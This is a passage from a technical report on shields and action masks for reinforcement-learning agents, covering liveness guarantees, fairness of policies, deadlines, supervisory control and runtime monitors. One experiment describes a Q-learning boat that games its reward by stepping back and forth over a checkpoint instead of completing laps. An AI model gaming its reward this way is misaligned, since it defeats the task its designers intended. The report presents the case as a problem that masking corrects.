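The original shield in this table allows whatever action the agent chooses when no action is admissible, and the agent then kept pumping despite the methane. With RepairRL, the agent obeyed the rules in every episode and earned far more than the fixed controller, which suggests that the repaired shield left the agent enough freedom to learn.

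The developers also added a liveness guarantee that high water always eventually clears. The agent can't ensure this if methane may persist forever, so they assumed that two consecutive steps without methane always eventually occur, which is enough time to pump the water out. Here the shield does bring about progress, but only because the pumping rule has a one-step deadline. The success rates in the table cover only the two safety rules.

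In the second experiment, Seaquest, a submarine must keep its oxygen from running out and eventually reach divers at each of four depths. It starts a dive with 64 units of oxygen and uses one per step. In deployment, this rate doubled once the supply had fallen to 48 units. RepairRL kept the oxygen rule and gave up the two deepest groups of divers. The submarine moves 4 units of depth per step, so a round trip to the third group, at depth 68, takes 34 steps. At the doubled rate, that trip needs 68 units of oxygen, more than the 64 the submarine starts with. A round trip to the second group, at depth 44, needs 44 units of oxygen.

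Over five random seeds, the repaired shield kept the submarine supplied with oxygen in every test episode, while the original failed in all of them. The reward with RepairRL averaged 58.8, compared with 75.6 for an agent trained with the repaired shield from the start, although both varied widely between seeds. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian never ran out of oxygen either, but earned only about 20 because they learned very cautious policies. The developers measured success by the oxygen rule alone, explaining that reaching the divers is "a liveness-type constraint that cannot be enforced". The reward is therefore the only sign of progress in these results.

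The timing of the fault also matters. The developers claim that the agent's current state always lies in the new winning region. But the check in step 2 only tests whether the agent could succeed from the beginning, and the current run may already be lost when the fault appears. In the experiment, the submarine was at most 64 units deep when the rate doubled, so it could surface using 32 of its 48 units of oxygen. The original shield would also have let it stay at depth 92 with 30 units left, since surfacing from there normally takes 23. If the rate had doubled at that point, surfacing would have taken 46 units, so no repair could have saved the submarine.

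### Two robots in a corridor

Shared resources test the idea well because each step can look harmless. Suppose two robots use a one-lane corridor of four cells where they can't turn around or reverse. One enters from the west and the other from the east, and both advance one cell. They now face each other in the middle. A shield that prevents only collisions would have allowed every step, but neither robot can ever leave.

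Engineers call this a deadlock, but if the robots may still wait, it is a livelock like the one in the Cellar.

Suppose one controller moves both robots, and each robot must get through the corridor infinitely often. With several goals, the algorithm runs the inner loop once for each and keeps only the states that survive all of them. This removes every state in which the robots face each other inside the corridor, even with empty cells between them. The shield therefore keeps the second robot out while the first is inside. If both are waiting to enter, it lets either one enter but not both at once, so masking each robot's actions independently of the other's choice wouldn't be enough.

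Each robot's goal then stays achievable, but the shield still allows one robot to starve the other by shuttling back and forth forever.

If each robot has its own controller, neither can guarantee its goal without assuming something about the other. *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* presents an algorithm that constructs suitable fairness assumptions for each agent. It also proves that GR(1) assumptions are sometimes insufficient, even when the agents could succeed by cooperating. The obstacle is circularity, as when each agent guarantees progress only if the other makes progress first.

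Operating systems have long faced the same problem with programs that compete for memory and devices. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Müller, 2025) discusses the Banker's algorithm as one way to avoid deadlocks. The algorithm grants a request only if the resulting state is safe, meaning that there is some order in which all the programs can get everything they may still need and finish. In the corridor, the western and eastern halves can be treated as two resources. If one robot holds the western half and the other asks for the eastern half, granting the request would leave no order in which both could finish, so the algorithm refuses.

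The Banker's algorithm excludes some states in the winning region because it uses only the maximum each program may request, not the order of its requests. Suppose both robots are heading east, and the first has moved on to the eastern half of the corridor. The second could safely enter the western half, but the algorithm keeps it out because the first robot's declared maximum still includes that half. A shield computed from a model of the corridor would let the second robot in.

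Factories provide a less artificial example. *Dynamic Scheduling for Flexible Manufacturing Systems Based on Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with four machines, each of which holds one part at a time. Parts of the first type go through machine 1, then machine 2 or 3, and finally machine 4. Parts of the second type go through machine 4, then 3, then 1. If a part of the first type is on machine 3 while one of the second type is on machine 4, each needs the machine that the other occupies. A scheduler that chose machines only by speed would cause this deadlock, because parts of the first type take 20 time units on machine 3 and 23 on machine 2.

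### Supervisors and learned schedules

Control engineers have studied such systems since the 1980s, when Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham founded supervisory control theory. The theory models a plant as an automaton that changes state when events occur. Some events, such as starting a machine, are controllable, while others, such as a breakdown, are not. A supervisor, which this report would call a mask, watches the events and disables some of the controllable ones. The supervisor doesn't dictate which of the remaining events occurs, as *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (2024) explains.

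Engineers usually want the supervisor to be nonblocking, which means that from every state the plant can reach, some sequence of events leads to a marked state, such as one in which all parts are finished. Among nonblocking supervisors, they look for the one that disables the least.

A nonblocking supervisor guarantees less than a liveness-preserving shield does. It ensures that a path to the marked state exists, but uncontrollable events may keep the plant from ever completing that path. With the gate in front of the Dock, a nonblocking supervisor would allow the robot to be in the Yard even without any assumption about the gate, because the gate might open. The weaker guarantee is enough if every event that is possible infinitely often eventually occurs. This is a fairness condition on the plant and on whatever chooses among the enabled events.

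A learned policy can choose among the actions a supervisor allows. For example, in *Reinforcement Learning for Task Specifications with Action-Constraints*, Raman, Shagrithaya and Bhatnagar (2022) run a version of Q-learning while a supervisor disables actions in each state so that the agent never completes a forbidden sequence.

Zielinski (2021), in *Flexible Control of Discrete Event Systems using Environment Simulation and Reinforcement Learning*, combined a learner with a nonblocking supervisor for a simulated automotive plant. The supervisor ruled out events that would lead to blocking, and the learner chose among the rest. This kept completion possible, but whether and how soon the plant finished its work depended on the learner's choices. Zielinski tested SARSA and a variant that looks several steps ahead. SARSA resembles Q-learning but updates its estimates using the action the agent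 takes next instead of the best one available. The results suggested a ninefold improvement in performance over "non-intelligent" decisions under the same kind of control, though a well-designed manual schedule would be harder to beat.

Müller trained policies to handle deadlocks without such a supervisor in simulated warehouses and compared them with rule-based methods. The learned policies did better in complex, congested layouts, particularly when the robots trained together but acted separately. In simpler or more spacious layouts, the rules remained competitive and needed less computation. However, a high success rate in simulation doesn't guarantee that two robots will never block each other in a corridor.

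## When random choice is enough to reach the goal

A liveness-preserving shield still relies on the policy to choose the action that makes progress. Suppose the robot in the Yard has such a shield, which admits only *wait* and *go*, and that the robot has learned nothing about the Dock and chooses *go* with probability 0.1 at every step. The chance that it is still waiting after *n* steps is 0.9ⁿ, which is about 35% after 10 steps and less than 0.003% after 100. The mean wait is 1/0.1 = 10 steps, and the robot eventually sets off with probability one.

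The run in which the policy waits forever is still possible but has probability zero, so the guarantee is almost-sure. A sure guarantee would have to hold on every possible run.

### Why a fair policy arrives

The same reasoning works well beyond the Yard. A policy is fair if, in any state it visits infinitely often, it takes every admissible action infinitely often. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, state the result as their Theorem 3: under a shield for a specification of the form "reach these states and avoid those", every fair policy that obeys the shield reaches the goal with probability one and never enters a forbidden state. The theorem has three premises:

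- The state space is finite.
- The shield keeps the goal achievable. From every state the agent can get into, some finite path of admissible actions and possible outcomes leads to the goal.
- The policy is fair.

To prove it, suppose a run never reaches the goal, and let *R* be the set of states it visits infinitely often. *R* isn't empty, because an infinite run through finitely many states must visit some of them infinitely often. In each state of *R*, the policy takes every admissible action infinitely often. Each possible outcome of an action has a fixed positive probability, so with probability one every outcome also occurs infinitely often. Any state that one admissible step can reach from *R* is therefore in *R*. Since a path of admissible steps leads from some state of *R* to the goal, every state on that path is in *R*, including the goal, which contradicts the assumption. The runs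 that never reach the goal must therefore have total probability zero.

Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020) sketch a shorter proof in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, where the theorem first appeared. They treat the policy and the environment together as a Markov chain and show that every group of states in which the chain can get trapped contains a goal state. This proof requires the chain to be finite, which it is if the policy's probabilities depend only on the current state. The longer proof also covers policies that change over time.

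The theorem covers reaching a goal once. For a recurring goal such as the Dock, it applies again after each visit, provided the shield also keeps the next visit achievable.

The assumption about the shield is weaker than in the games against an adversarial environment, because the environment now behaves randomly. If the gate in front of the Dock opens with probability 0.05 at each step, the model already implies that it opens infinitely often, so the designer no longer has to assume this.

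Staying within a region of this kind doesn't guarantee that an agent satisfies the specification, because a robot that waits in the Yard forever also stays within the region. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) leaves out the fairness condition when it describes such an agent as guaranteed to satisfy the specification. Fairness doesn't require randomness. A robot that goes at every tenth step is fair, and it never waits longer than ten steps.

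### Agents that can't see the state

Both papers state the theorem for agents with limited sensors. Such an agent can't observe the state directly, but it can track its belief support, which is the set of states it might be in. After each action, the agent updates this set to include every state it could have reached from the old set that fits its new observation. If fog hides whether the robot is in the Yard or at the Dock, its belief support is {Yard, Dock}, and the shield allows an action only if it is acceptable in both places.

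Whether the agent can still succeed depends only on which states are in this set, not on their probabilities, so the shield's designer needs to know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. A finite number of states gives a finite number of belief supports, and the proof still holds with belief supports in place of states. But the number of belief supports can be very large. One maze that Junges and colleagues used has 37 states and about 1.1 billion belief supports.

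If the shield is computed for the largest possible winning region, it doesn't exclude any policy that reaches the goal with probability one. *Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2014) shows that a policy with any chance of taking an action that leads out of that region doesn't reach the goal with probability one.

### How a policy stops being fair

Junges and colleagues remark that most reinforcement learning policies are fair because they choose at random among all actions. This is a reasonable view of a policy in training, but engineers often deploy a trained policy by always taking its top-ranked action. Suppose the network gives *wait* a probability of 0.6 and *go* 0.4. If the robot samples from these probabilities, it leaves the Yard after 2.5 steps on average, but with the same network and shield, it never leaves if it always takes the top-ranked action.

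If the designer freezes the network and keeps sampling, the policy is fair in principle, since the softmax function gives every admissible action a positive probability. (In practice, computer arithmetic rounds very small probabilities to zero. With ordinary 32-bit numbers this happens once an action's score is about 104 below the highest.)

A policy that keeps changing while it acts can fail more subtly. Suppose the probability of *go* at step *n* is 1/(*n* + 1)². It is positive at every step, but the chance that the robot never leaves is

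(1 − 1/2²) × (1 − 1/3²) × (1 − 1/4²) × … = 1/2

So the robot has a one-half probability of staying in the Yard forever. Carr and colleagues give a policy that "takes every allowed action with positive probability" as an example of fairness, which is right when the probabilities are fixed but not when they change, as they do here.

If the probability of *go* is 1/(*n* + 1) instead, the chance of still waiting after *n* steps is

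1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × *n*/(*n* + 1) = 1/(*n* + 1)

This tends to zero, so the robot leaves with probability one. The mean wait is infinite, because it is the sum of the chances of still waiting after 0, 1, 2, … steps, which is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …. *A new rule for almost-certain termination of probabilistic- and demonic programs* (McIver and Morgan, 2016) analyses both processes as programs that may or may not stop. The processes differ in whether the probabilities of *go* add up to infinity. If they do, the robot is certain to leave. If their sum is finite and none of them equals 1, it may stay forever.

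Real learning schedules come close to this boundary. *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) relies on exactly the fairness condition to prove that SARSA learns an optimal policy. One schedule it recommends explores at random with probability *c*/*n* on the *n*th visit to a state, where *c* is between 0 and 1, and otherwise takes the action that currently looks best. This schedule is fair, but with *c* = 0.5, a robot that has come to prefer waiting picks *go* with probability only 0.25/*n*. After 10,000 steps it is still in the Yard with probability about 8%, and its mean wait is infinite.

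Other algorithms can reduce an action's probability so fast that the agent may never choose it again. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, studied agents that choose repeatedly among a fixed set of actions with positive, noise-free rewards. They proved that natural policy gradient, the prototype for widely used algorithms such as PPO, has a positive probability of settling on any one of the actions, including a bad one. Each time the agent samples an action, the update raises that action's score and makes the agent more likely to sample it again. If the agent keeps sampling the same action, the probabilities of the others shrink exponentially, so their sum over all steps is finite, as in the 1/(*n* + 1)² example.

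Suppose such a learner starts with even odds of *wait* and *go*, earns 0.5 for waiting, and uses a learning rate of 2. It then has about a 41% chance of never trying *go*, however large the reward for going is. In the same setting, the ordinary softmax policy gradient converges to the best action, although more slowly.

### Traps and endless roads

Fairness does harm if the shield doesn't keep the goal achievable. With a shield that only prevents crashes, *descend* remains admissible. A fair policy has to choose it eventually, so the robot ends up in the Cellar with probability one. An unfair policy that never chose *descend* would do better. If the fair policy chooses *go* twice as often as *descend*, the robot visits the Dock only twice on average before it ends up in the Cellar.

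The state space has to be finite because fairness only constrains what the policy does in states it keeps returning to. Suppose the Dock lies at the end of a road that is infinite in the other direction, and at every cell the robot moves towards the Dock with probability 1/3 and away from it with probability 2/3. The Dock is always achievable, and both actions always have a fixed positive probability. But a robot that starts *s* cells away reaches the Dock with probability only 1/2ˢ. Otherwise it drifts away, visits each cell finitely often and satisfies the definition of fairness trivially.

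McIver and Morgan use a similar walk to show why infinite systems are harder. Their main tool is a zero-one law, which says that if the chance of eventually reaching the target is at least some fixed ε > 0 from every state, then that chance is one. Such an ε always exists in a finite system where the policy's probabilities are fixed and the goal is always achievable. On the endless road, there is no such ε because the chance from state s is 1/2ˢ, which gets arbitrarily close to zero as s grows.

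A wall across the road would make the state space finite again and restore the guarantee, but the robot would still take unreasonably long to reach the Dock. With ten cells of road between the Dock and the wall, a robot starting one step from the Dock would need 3,069 steps on average to reach it.

### How long probability one can take

For fixed probabilities, the proof can be extended to bound the mean time to the goal. Let *N* be the number of steps in the longest of the shortest paths to the goal, and let *q* be the smallest probability of any step on those paths. From any state, the agent reaches the goal within *N* steps with probability at least *q*ᴺ. If it fails, the same holds from the state it is then in. The mean time to the goal is therefore at most *N*/*q*ᴺ. In the Yard this gives 1/0.1 = 10 steps, which is exact. In general the bound grows exponentially with the distance to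 the goal, and sometimes the true time does too.

Consider a building with 20 junctions in a row. At each one the robot turns left or right, and a wrong turn takes it back to the entrance. A shield has to admit both turns, because the goal is still achievable from the entrance. If the robot chooses at even odds, it needs 20 correct choices in a row. Let *E*(*k*) be the mean number of steps to get *k* in a row. The robot first needs *E*(*k* − 1) steps to get *k* − 1 in a row, and then makes one more choice, after which it has to start again half the time:

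*E*(*k*) = *E*(*k* − 1) + 1 + ½ *E*(*k*), so *E*(*k*) = 2*E*(*k* − 1) + 2

With *E*(0) = 0, this gives *E*(*k*) = 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 2, and *E*(20) = 2,097,150. At one step per second, the robot would take about 24 days to finish a task that a competent policy completes in 20 seconds. The chance that it succeeds within its first 100 steps is about 1 in 26,000, so a learner rewarded only at the end would rarely receive a reward to learn from.

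The theorem gives the same guarantee for every row of the following table:

| Probability of the correct turn | Mean number of steps |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 10²⁰ |
| 0.5 | 2,097,150 |
| 0.9 | 72 |
| 0.99 | 22 |

The speed comes from what the policy has learned.

### What happened in experiments

Carr and colleagues tested shields in six small grid worlds where the agent sees only part of its surroundings and usually gets a substantial reward only for completing the task. They used five deep learning algorithms and limited most episodes to 100 steps. For REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, they trained agents over 5,000 episodes in each world. Agents without a shield broke the safety rules in 3,153 of these episodes on average, while agents with a shield never broke them.

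The results on progress were more mixed. In Obstacle, the agent has to find the exit of a maze full of traps, and it can't tell exactly where it is or how far each move will take it. Without the shield, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps. With the shield, it couldn't crash, and it reached the exit after about 47 steps, well within the limit.

Random choice was much less effective in Evade, where the agent has to get to a door without being caught by a faster robot. The shielded random agent reached the door in 8% of episodes, compared with about 1% without the shield, even though episodes could last 350 steps. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which, as Carr and colleagues acknowledge, sets no limit on the number of steps. But a learner needs to reach the door within an episode to find out that it is worth reaching, and the REINFORCE agent benefited only marginally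 from the shield here.

The shield could even hinder progress. In Refuel, a rover has to cross a grid without running out of energy, and its moves don't always turn out as intended. The shield made the rover turn back to recharge whenever it risked getting stranded, so it sometimes needed several attempts to cross. When episodes were very short, the shielded rover never arrived, while an unshielded one often arrived in under 13 steps by taking that risk. The difference shrank as episodes got longer.

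The livelock from the Yard also occurred in a fourth world, Avoid, where the agent had to cross a grid patrolled by other robots and lost 1 point per step. Without a shield, the agent learned to stay in a corner that the patrols couldn't reach. It scored −100, while the best policy would have scored 991. A shield would presumably have let the agent stay there too, since it could still reach the goal from the corner.

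In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) divide each environment into parts and compute a shield for each, which makes shields practical for environments about a hundred times larger than before.

### Keeping a policy fair

A common way to keep a policy random is to add an entropy bonus to the reward. The bonus is the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads its choices, multiplied by a weight τ. The best policy for this modified objective chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(*Q*/τ), where *Q* is the action's long-run value, including future bonuses. Every admissible action then has a positive probability, so this policy is fair.

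The robot may still wait a long time before it acts. If *go* is worth 1 point less than *wait*, the robot chooses *go* with probability 1/(1 + exp(1/τ)) at each step. The mean wait is about 8 steps for τ = 0.5, but about 22,000 for τ = 0.1. A larger bonus shortens the wait, but it also moves the policy further from the one that earns the most actual reward. The formula describes only the policy that is optimal with the bonus included. Mei and colleagues cite proofs that training with an entropy bonus converges to that policy, but the proofs assume exact gradients, not gradients estimated from samples.

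A more direct method is to require the policy to choose every admissible action with probability at least ε. The policy is then fair whatever it has learned, and the robot's mean wait in the Yard is at most 1/ε. The shield keeps the forced exploration safe. A designer can impose this minimum by mixing a little uniform random choice into the deployed policy, although Mei and colleagues call a related assumption, that sampling probabilities stay bounded away from zero, impractical for the algorithms they analyse.

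The drawback is that the agent sometimes has to take actions it knows to be bad. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a three-state example. The best policy is worth 75.8 from one of the states, but an agent that has to explore half the time can achieve at most 58.8. The best action in that state also changes, because the route that used to be better leads to a state where a random choice loses a lot of value.

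In the building with 20 junctions, a floor of ε = 0.1 raises the average number of steps from 20 to about 72 for a policy that would otherwise always take the correct turn. If the policy would otherwise always take the wrong turn, the same floor guarantees that it reaches the goal with probability one, but only after about 10²⁰ steps on average.

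## Why a list of permitted actions cannot express "eventually"

A fair policy gets the robot out of the Yard only because it must eventually choose *go*. It would be more reliable if the mask ensured that the robot reached the Dock, even under a policy that would otherwise wait forever. Ideally, the mask would allow exactly the runs that visit the Dock infinitely often, but no mask can do this, however much memory or computing power it has.

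### What a mask can exclude

A mask allows an infinite run if it allows each action at the step where the policy takes it. Each action is in some finite prefix of the run, so the mask allows the run exactly when it allows every finite prefix.

If a mask excludes a run, that run contains a first inadmissible action, say at step *n*. Every other run with the same first *n* steps contains the same action after the same history, so the mask excludes those runs too. The runs that a mask admits therefore form a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense.

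In the Yard, the robot can wait any finite number of times and still go on to make endless trips to the Dock. A mask that allows every good run must therefore allow another wait after any number of waits, so it also allows the bad run in which the robot waits in the Yard forever. The strictest mask that keeps every good run is the liveness-preserving shield, which blocks only *ram* and *descend*.

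The usual specification language for shields has the same limit. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, Alechina and Logan describe the language as a fragment of temporal logic with operators for "next" and "always" but none for "eventually".

### A limit for any amount of patience

A mask can still force the robot to dock if it excludes some good runs along with the bad ones. Let *M*ₖ be the mask that blocks *ram* and *descend* and admits at most *k* waits in a row. After *k* waits, *go* is the only admissible action. The robot therefore gets back to the Dock within *k* + 2 steps of each visit, because the trip takes one *return*, at most *k* waits and one *go*.

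Any particular *k* is arbitrary. *M*₅ excludes a robot that waits six steps before every trip, even though it fulfils its duty. *M*₆ admits that robot but excludes one that waits seven steps.

We can't avoid the choice by combining all these masks so that an action is admissible if at least one of them admits it. After *n* waits, *M*ₙ₊₁ still admits another, so the combined mask always admits *wait* and the robot can stay in the Yard forever. The combined mask therefore doesn't enforce the duty, even though each mask in the family does.

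Therefore, no enforcing mask is the most permissive. Such a mask would have to allow everything that any *M*ₖ allows, including every finite number of waits, so it would also allow waiting forever.

Safety objectives don't have this problem, because the rule "stay in the winning region" allows every run that any winning strategy allows. *Permissive strategies* (Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz, 2002) proved that safety objectives are essentially the only ones with a most permissive winning strategy. Suppose some losing run *P* stays inside the winning region. For any finite number of steps, some winning strategy follows *P* that far and then switches to a strategy that wins from there. A most permissive strategy would have to allow all these beginnings, and therefore *P* itself. In the Yard, *P* is the run that waits forever, and the switch is to *go*.

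### Every sure guarantee contains a deadline

The masks *M*ₖ enforce docking by setting a deadline. Any mask that surely enforces a goal also sets a deadline, even if its designer never chose one explicitly.

Assume there are finitely many actions, each action has finitely many possible outcomes, and the mask always allows at least one action. If every run the mask allows after some history *h* eventually reaches the goal, then there is a number *N* such that all these runs reach it within *N* steps of *h*.

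The proof uses a tree with *h* at the root. Its other nodes are the admitted continuations of *h* that haven't reached the goal, and each step down the tree adds one admissible action and one possible outcome. Every node has finitely many children. If no *N* existed, the tree would contain continuations of every length, so it would be infinite.

König's lemma says that an infinite tree in which every node has finitely many children contains an infinite branch. The root has infinitely many descendants but only finitely many children, so at least one child must also have infinitely many descendants. The same argument applies to that child, and repeating it at each step produces an infinite branch.

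The branch is an infinite run that never reaches the goal. The mask allows every finite beginning of this run, so it allows the whole run, which contradicts the assumption. The tree is therefore finite, and *N* can be one more than its depth.

The bound depends on the history and may grow as the run continues. A mask could allow one wait before the first trip, two before the second and *n* before the *n*th. The next visit to the Dock always has a deadline, but no single number limits all the gaps between visits. This mask has to count trips without limit. If a mask has only *m* memory states and the environment has *s* states, every gap is at most *ms* steps. In a longer gap, some combination of memory and environment state would occur twice before the agent reached the Dock, and the agent could repeat the steps in between forever.

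The bound also means that any mask that enforces the duty in the Yard can be loosened and still enforce it. If a mask allows at most *N* waits at the start, the designer can add a run that waits *N* + 1 times and then alternates *go* and *return*.

Finite branching is essential, since a tree with infinitely many children at one node can have branches of every finite length and no infinite one. The guarantee must also be sure, meaning that it holds on every branch and not just with probability one. Suppose the robot's wheels slip, so that *go* works only half the time, and the mask blocks everything in the Yard except *go*. The robot reaches the Dock with probability one, after two attempts on average. But the chance that it is still in the Yard after *N* attempts is 1/2ᴺ, which is never zero. The tree now has an infinite branch, in which *go* fails every time, although this branch has probability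 zero.

Because the wheels can slip, a shield that must hold on every possible run also cannot guarantee any deadline. With one step left, *go* might fail, so the construction removes that state from the winning region. It then removes the state with two steps left, and so on, until nothing remains. The designer can only set a deadline that holds with high probability. For example, at least one of ten attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 1/1024, or about 99.9%.

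### Monitors that stop, delay or insert

Schneider (2000) studied a similar question in computer security. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, he showed that a monitor that watches a program step by step and stops it when it is about to break a rule can enforce only safety properties. The monitor has no information about the program's later steps, and the program might stop at any moment, so every finite history the monitor accepts must be acceptable even if nothing follows it.

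In one of Schneider's examples, a seller has received a payment. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except deliver the service, but it can't make the seller deliver, because the seller may stop acting altogether. A mask can do more if the agent has to choose an action at every step. When *go* is the only admissible action, the robot goes. But this works only while the policy keeps running, and if its software hangs, the mask can't make the robot move.

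Schneider also noted that monitors combine easily. Together they enforce all their rules, because stopping a program early never breaks a safety property. But an agent with a goal fails if it stops early, and two masks that each make sense can together leave it no action. This happened when one rule banned waiting in the Yard and another banned *go* just after a return.

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) considers a more powerful monitor, the edit automaton, which can also suppress a program's actions and insert actions of its own. It can hold back a series of actions while the program runs as if they had taken effect, then release them all once the series satisfies the rule.

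This is enough to enforce some properties that aren't safety properties. In one example from Ligatti and colleagues, a program that does anything at all must eventually perform an audit. The monitor holds back every action until the program performs the audit. If the program never does, the monitor releases nothing, and the rule counts an empty output as valid. The monitor has enforced "eventually" only in the sense that nothing happens without an audit, since it doesn't make the program perform one.

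The monitor could insert an audit itself, but it would need a deadline for doing so. Ligatti and colleagues require a monitor to leave valid runs unchanged, and after any finite wait the program might still go on to perform the audit. Any deadline would therefore change some runs that would have been valid without the intervention.

They proved that edit automata can enforce every "infinite renewal" property that is decidable on finite histories and counts the empty history as valid. In an infinite renewal property, an infinite run is valid exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are valid. The Dock duty has this form if the valid finite histories are the empty one and those that end at the Dock. But the rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens doesn't have this form when there are several resources. A program can keep opening the next resource before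 it closes the previous one. Every resource then gets closed, but they are never all closed at once, so a monitor that waited for that moment would never release anything.

Delaying actions makes little sense for a robot. Suppose the policy proposes *wait*, *wait*, *wait* and *go*, and the monitor holds back the waits until it receives *go*. The robot stands in the Yard the whole time, just as it would have if the monitor had let the waits through. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't simulate sending an email if the program needs the reply. Similarly, after most physical actions, the policy needs the resulting observation before it can choose the next action. Ligatti and colleagues add that some actions have a different effect if they happen later.

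Delaying execution can work when the policy proposes a whole plan. If a simulator reliably predicts each plan's outcome, a monitor can reject plans that don't end at the Dock and release the first one that does. But the policy may never produce such a plan.

Inserting an action makes more sense, as long as the monitor can carry it out. Basin and colleagues (2012) refined Schneider's setting by separating the actions a monitor can control from those it can only observe, such as the passage of time. Schneider had already pointed out that a monitor can enforce a maximum wait measured in execution steps, by stopping the program, but not one measured in seconds, because it can't stop time. A robot with a ten-step limit may therefore still be late if a single step can take an hour.

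### Computing a mask with a counter

In the Yard, the mask should obviously count waits. In a larger environment, an agent may wander through many states without reaching its goal, and it is less clear what to count. Bernet and colleagues give a general method.

They work with parity games, in which every state has a whole number and the agent wins a run if the smallest number that occurs infinitely often is even. Every objective that a finite automaton on infinite runs can express fits this format, although the translation may enlarge the game. For the robot, the Dock has number 0, and the Yard, the Cellar and Crash have number 1.

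Since no most permissive strategy exists, Bernet and colleagues settle for one that allows every run of every memoryless winning strategy. (A memoryless strategy bases its choice only on the current state, though it may allow several actions there.) For the robot, their construction works as follows:

1. Keep a count that rises by one whenever the robot acts in a state numbered 1 and returns to zero when it leaves the Dock.
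2. Set the limit to the number of states numbered 1, which is three here, and treat a higher count as a violation.
3. Solve the resulting safety game and admit every action that stays in its winning region.

A run that never exceeds the limit must keep returning to the Dock, so the mask enforces the duty. The limit is also high enough to permit every memoryless winning strategy. If such a strategy let the robot visit the same state twice between visits to the Dock, the robot could repeat that loop forever, and the strategy wouldn't be winning.

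The mask needs only one stored number per state, the highest count from which the agent can still win. This is 2 for the Yard and 3 for the Dock, and the Cellar and Crash have none. The mask admits an action if the new count doesn't exceed the number stored for the next state. At count 2 in the Yard, both *wait* and *go* raise the count to 3. This is too high for the Yard, where *wait* leads, but allowed for the Dock, where *go* leads. The mask therefore admits two waits.

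That number does not depend on how long the robot ought to wait. If the designer deletes the Cellar and Crash before starting, the limit falls to one and the mask allows no waits. Both masks meet the definition, because the only memoryless winning strategy in the Yard is to go immediately. A designer can raise the limit to give the policy more freedom.

For a goal that the agent must visit infinitely often, the construction multiplies the size of the game by the limit plus one. Objectives with several odd numbers need a counter for each, so the game can grow exponentially. *Down the Borel Hierarchy* (Neider, Rabinovich and Zimmermann, 2014) extends the approach to Muller games, where the winner depends on exactly which states occur infinitely often. Its safety game tracks how many times in a row a run has completed a losing set of states without leaving it, and the agent must keep this score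 below three. For a game with *n* states, the safety game has at most (*n*!)³ states.

Another way to compare masks is to measure how much they block. *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (2011) measures this by the average number or weight of the transitions a strategy blocks, and shows that computing the best achievable value is in both NP and coNP. Apart from the permanent bans on *ram* and *descend*, *M*ₖ blocks an action at most once every *k* + 2 steps. A larger limit restricts the policy less on average but allows a longer delay. Strategy templates avoid this choice by leaving part of the obligation to the policy.

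### Writing rules about the past

A designer can also write a mask with memory by hand. In *Pure-Past Action Masking* (2024), Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues give each action its own formula about the history, and the action is admissible when its formula is true. The formulas use past versions of the temporal operators, such as "at the previous step" and "since". For the Yard, write *w* for "the last action was *wait*" and ⊖ for "at the previous step". The formula for *wait* could be

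¬(*w* ∧ ⊖*w*)

This makes *wait* admissible unless the last two actions were waits. If *go* is always admissible and *ram* and *descend* never are, the result is *M*₂.

To update a formula, the mask needs only the current observation and the truth values of the formula's parts at the previous step, so the amount of memory it uses stays the same however long the run lasts.

Varricchione and colleagues add these truth values to the state the learner observes. They prove that an optimal policy based on this larger state is also optimal among all policies that obey the mask. The number of added features grows linearly with the length of the formulas, but the number of states may grow exponentially.

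Varricchione and colleagues also prove that past formulas can reproduce any shield, provided the mask has the same information, including the state of the shield's model. Past formulas avoid the computationally demanding translation of a temporal-logic specification into an automaton, but the designer has to work out when each action is safe, which the shield construction would do automatically. They also assume, without proof, that at least one action is always admissible, so the designer has to check this separately.

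In one experiment, a boat had to sail clockwise around a track with four checkpoints. It lost 1 point per step and earned 3 for entering a checkpoint from the correct side. By stepping back and forth over a single checkpoint, it could earn 1 point every two steps, and no other behaviour earned more. An ordinary Q-learning agent did this. It made as many anticlockwise moves as clockwise ones, so its performance score was 0.

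The mask allowed or blocked each direction depending on the last checkpoint the boat had passed. The boat could move west, for example, only if that checkpoint was the southern or the eastern one. This blocked every backward move, and the masked agent learned to complete laps and reached the maximum score of 100. These are median results over ten runs of 200,000 training steps.

The boat made progress because of both the mask and the reward. After the eastern checkpoint, the mask allows the boat to move south or west, and one of these moves may run into a wall. If hitting a wall leaves the boat where it is, the mask allows it to stay there forever by repeating that move. The penalty for each step gave the agent a reason to keep making progress instead.

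A second experiment used memory to prevent repetition. A robot served drinks and snacks to four guests but couldn't remember whom it had served or tell which guests were children. The mask tracked both and blocked *serve* when a guest had already had that kind of item or when the robot was about to give a child alcohol. The masked robot learned to complete all four tasks faster than a robot that only received extra rewards for following the rules. The robot without the mask broke the rules a median of 164.5 times.

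### Deadlines and fallback controllers

In practice, a designer who wants a mask to guarantee progress has to choose a deadline and make sure the agent can always meet it. One way is to use a fallback controller, a simple policy that reaches the goal within a known number of steps. The learned policy acts freely while there is time to spare, and the fallback takes over when there isn't.

Let *d*(*s*) be the largest number of steps the fallback could need from state *s*, let *c* be the number of steps since the last visit to the goal, and let *T* be the deadline. In state *s*, the mask admits an action if every possible next state *s*′ satisfies

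*c* + 1 + *d*(*s*′) ≤ *T*

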